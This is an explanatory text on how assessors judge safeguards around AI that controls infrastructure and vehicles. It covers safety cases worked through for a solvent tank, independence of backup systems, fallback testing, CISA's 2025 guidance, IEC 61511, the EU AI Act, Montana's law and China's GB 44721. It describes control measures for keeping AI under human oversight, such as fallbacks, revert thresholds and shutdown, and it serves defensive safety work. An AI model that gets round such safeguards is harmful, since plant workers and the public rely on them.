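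## Judging whether the safeguards are enough: safety cases, standards and law

A regulator, an insurer or a company's own safety manager may have to judge AI safeguards they did not build. The builders can easily hand over thousands of pages of test results, but the assessor needs to know what those results are supposed to establish. A safety case sets this out in writing.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

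A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It makes claims, such as "the backup controller stops nine in ten overflows", and supports them with evidence, which is whatever people have measured, inspected or proved. It should also explain why the evidence supports the claims, but companies often leave this explanation out. Thirty successful tests of the backup support the claim about overflows only if the tests resemble the situations in which the AI would overfill the tank in operation.

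For the solvent tank, the main claim could be that, while this version of the AI controls the inlet, the tank overflows at most once in 10,000 years on average. It rests on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would start at most one overflow every two years | Six years' worth of failure-free running under supervision | An update, a new product, or a season the trial left out |
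| The backup stops nine in ten of these | 30 successful tests, some with storm inflows | Every test took place in calm weather |
| The safety system misses at most 1 in 500 of the rest | 1,500 successful tests, and records from valves that had stood still | Someone left it bypassed after maintenance |
| The backup and the safety system fail independently of the AI and of each other | Drawings of sensors, power and wiring, and tests that stress both safeguards at once | Both sensors misread foam |
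| The other four claims stay true | Proof tests, a log of changes, and records of restarts | Nobody has updated the case since the AI went live |

If the first four claims hold, the main claim follows by multiplication. The fourth deserves most of the assessor's time. Suppose the assessor sees a 1 in 20 chance that the safeguards share a fault nobody has found, and that with such a fault the tank would overflow once a century. The expected rate is then

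$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006 \text{ overflows a year}$$

That is six times the target, and most of it comes from the doubt about independence. Another thousand tests of the safety system alone would hardly change the result, but it might change if someone spent an afternoon tracing cables to check that independence.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. A company can partly correct for this by paying someone competent to write a case that the tank is unsafe, and giving the assessor both cases.

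### What to ask to see

The hazard analysis should come before the design decisions it is meant to shape. An assessor can ask which features of the plant exist because of the analysis. If there are none, someone probably wrote it after the design was done. The assessor can also pick one unsafe command, such as closing the inlet too late, and trace it to a requirement, a safeguard and a test. For a language-model agent, the assessor should compare the tools listed in the analysis with the tools the agent can call today.

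To judge whether the AI, the backup and the safety system are independent, the assessor needs a diagram of everything they share, including power supplies, network switches, clocks, maintenance laptops and the technician who calibrates the sensors. The assessor can then pick a few items and ask what each system does when that item fails. They should also ask which accounts can change the safety system's settings, and whether the AI's computer can reach any of those accounts.

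Fallback test records should contain some failures. Suppose a company has ten such tanks, tests each backup once a year, and assumes in its safety case that a backup develops a hidden fault once in five years. The tests should then find about two faults a year. If they have found none in three years, when about six were due, the probability of that happening by luck is roughly

$$e^{-6} \approx 0.25\%$$

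Either the backups are much better than the company assumed or the tests don't find faults. A common reason tests miss faults is that a technician frees a sticky valve before testing it, so the records should describe the equipment as the technician found it.

The assessor should ask about staffing in the worst hour. For a robotaxi company, that means asking how long a fire crew has ever spent on hold, and how many cars the company could clear if a hundred stopped at once. The assessor could also call the emergency line unannounced on a Saturday night. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives a benchmark for how companies train, qualify and assess remote assistants, though a well-trained team can still be too small. At the tank, the assessor should ask who walks to the hand valve while the console operator deals with a second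 alarm.

An assessor can judge restart rules most easily by reviewing the last real trip. They can ask who returned control to the AI, what cause those people had found for the trip, and which safeguards they tested first. A form with two signatures but no cause suggests that they restarted the AI because of pressure to resume production.

### Signs of a weak case

In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. A company makes the same mistake if it cites two years without an incident as evidence that its AI is safe, even though it updated the AI eleven times in those two years.

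Other warning signs are easy to spot. A company may report average response times when only the slowest matter, or cite a guardrail's success rate measured on a different model. It may rely on an operator to step in without comparing the time available with the time needed, or present a certificate for one valve as if it covered the plant. A company that can't name any result that would make it withdraw the AI is probably the most worrying, because it seems to have reached its conclusion before looking at the evidence.

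### The December 2025 guidance

The closest thing to an official checklist for AI in operational technology is the guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job as well. The NSA, one of the nine, summarises this as adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

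The agencies advise owners to test in stages and to check for slow responses and trouble communicating with older equipment. They also want thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, which could be minimum performance or safety levels for the AI's outputs. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should also add the AI's new ways of failing, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and incident procedures.

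Some of this has to go into the purchase contract. Suppliers increasingly build AI into the controllers they sell, and a plant cannot bypass a feature that only the supplier can switch off. The agencies therefore want the operator to control when AI features are on, and advise buyers to ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

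All of this is voluntary, and the agencies give no number for when to revert. The document's few figures, such as keeping data traffic below 80% of the network's capacity, come from a fictional example about generator maintenance. Leaving the numbers to owners is defensible, since the right threshold for a turbine would be useless for a tank. But an owner could follow the guidance on paper and still set a threshold that the AI will never cross. The assessor should therefore ask for the actual values, which at the tank could be a level reading of 9.45 metres, ten seconds without a message from the AI, or two occasions in a year when a safeguard had to prevent an overflow. The assessor should also ask when the AI was last removed from control because of each threshold.

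### What the technical standards require

IEC 61511 applies the general safety standard, IEC 61508, to the process industry, so it is the relevant standard for the tank's safety system. It covers the system from hazard analysis to removal. Its requirements include proof tests, written controls on bypasses, a review before any change, and an assessment that includes someone from outside the project team.

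IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction engineers can credit to the ordinary control system. A protection layer in that system counts for at most a tenfold reduction, unless the company builds it to the standard's requirements for safety systems. When the ordinary control system causes the trouble, engineers may credit only one further layer within it. The tank's calculation is just within this limit, with the AI as the cause and the backup as the one layer. The company would get no extra credit for adding a second software check to the same control system, however good the check was. A supplier's "SIL 2" certificate covers the safety function, not the AI.

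For AI itself, the main document has been ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), the international report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduced. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements to comply with. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, adds requirements, guidance and worked examples. The documents in the series are technical specifications, which rank below full international standards and which ISO and IEC use when methods in a subject are still developing. If a supplier claims conformity, the assessor should ask which part and edition the claim covers.

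Two standards for vehicles deal with problems that IEC 61508 handles badly. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, as when a Waymo car detected floodwater and drove into it. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduce the risk in the known hazardous ones and search for hazardous ones nobody has thought of. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It contains long lists of topics, and the case must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply, but the standard sets no maximum crash rate. A careless company could still produce a document in the right format, so much depends on the assessor.

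Aviation has a standard for the Simplex idea, ASTM F3269, which describes how to keep an aircraft within safe bounds when it contains a function too complex to verify. *GURU* describes the standard for how to develop airborne AI as still in development. The paper also argues that nuclear, aviation and space authorities are converging on an independent check of every consequential action. Employees of a company whose product follows this pattern wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that their evidence ranges from a proposed rule to research papers and does not amount to a single certification scheme.

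CISA and its partners add that existing international standards for AI mostly suit office computing. At present, an assessor of a plant like the one with the tank has to use IEC 61511 for the safety system and a safety case for everything else.

### Binding rules in the EU and Montana

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve this. People overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. That wording suits a machine tool better than a power grid, which cannot simply halt.

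The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems now apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Suppliers in this category assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner.

The solvent tank is not on this list, because a chemical plant supplies none of those things. Even at a waterworks, it can be hard to tell what counts as a safety component. An AI that stops a pump when the pressure gets too high clearly does. It is less clear whether an AI that sets the pump's speed to save electricity does, since its purpose isn't safety but it could burst a pipe. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people, which suggests that this AI is covered. However, the recitals, which explain the law's intent,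 describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it but that it doesn't need in order to function. A supplier could therefore argue that its energy-saving controller is not covered. If that argument succeeded, the controller would have fewer duties than the AI that stops the pump, despite having more power to cause an accident.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, mainly restricts the state's power to regulate computing. It also requires anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. They can write the policy after the AI is in use, and an assessor could learn more from a single fallback test than from such a policy. The enacted text doesn't require a way to shut the AI down, although an earlier version of the bill did and news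 reports often say the law does.

### China's standard for automated driving

China's GB 44721-2026 is much more specific. It applies from 1 July 2027 to passenger and freight vehicles with level 3 or level 4 automation. Companies may not make, sell or import vehicles that fail a mandatory standard, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models. The Beijing News reports that the June 2026 approval draft gives already approved vehicle types an extra year.

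The draft required a car to manage with its own systems and a reasonable control strategy if the connection became unstable or remote assistance failed, according to 凤凰网科技. 刘 (2026) adds in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批* that a level 4 system must not depend on remote assistance to drive, and must keep doing all of the driving while it receives help. TechNode reports that the final text, now public, also covers remote assistance.

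This rule might not have prevented the stoppage in Wuhan. A car can stop in its lane using only its own systems, so the dispute would be over whether stopping there was "reasonable" on an elevated road. The law firm Sidley's commentary on an earlier draft, *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), noted that such words appear throughout the draft and leave much open to interpretation.

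The central requirement is also general. The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* reports that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. No approval test can show this directly. If such drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, a company would need 300 million kilometres without one to support the claim, by the rule of three.

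China therefore relies on several kinds of evidence. The industry ministry describes an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a check of the safety case, and confirmation tests by an outside laboratory on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The safety case must set out claims, arguments and evidence, and manufacturers must show that their simulations agree with tests of real cars. According to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, a 17-page appendix explains how to compile the safety case, and regulators can return periodically to review the company's safety management.

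### Fixed rules or goals

Shanghai has gone further by setting numerical limits in its rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026. A company has 15 minutes to send staff to a stranded driverless car, and each remote safety officer may supervise one car, or up to three with approval. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* also lists crashes and other serious events after which a company must suspend its tests immediately.

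Anyone can check the 15-minute rule with a watch. Fixed rules like this treat all companies alike, and a regulator with few engineers can enforce them. A company that is losing money also can't easily argue its way out of them. The staffing limit is far stricter than Waymo's ratio of one assistant for every 43 cars, though Waymo's assistants only give advice.

The drawback is that a company can meet a numerical requirement and still be unprepared. A company with ten crews can reach a single stranded car in time, but if a hundred cars stop, it will be late for most of them. Fixed rules can also make a bad design compulsory. Before Wuhan, for example, a rule that every robotaxi must stop as soon as it loses its connection would have sounded prudent. Rules also go out of date quickly. The United Nations approved a global regulation for automated driving in June 2026, and by November seven of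 its backers, including China, the EU and the United States, had proposed a programme of amendments with drafts due as late as January 2029.

Goal-based rules let the company choose the design but require it to show that the result is safe. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that operators should have to demonstrate the safety of their own installations, because compliance with detailed regulations had not ensured safety. The same reasoning applies to AI that controls infrastructure, because the safe state is different for a tank, a train and a grid. But how strict these rules are in practice depends on who judges whether the company has met the goal. Companies can usually afford more engineers than their regulator, and they choose which evidence to present.

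Regulators should probably set goals for the design and fixed numerical requirements for whatever outsiders depend on. They should not prescribe the constant in a safety filter, but they can require a company to answer a fire crew's call within a minute, even during a blackout, and to publish the cause of a mass stoppage within three months. The exact figures are debatable, but a company that can't meet any such figure would have trouble making a convincing safety case.
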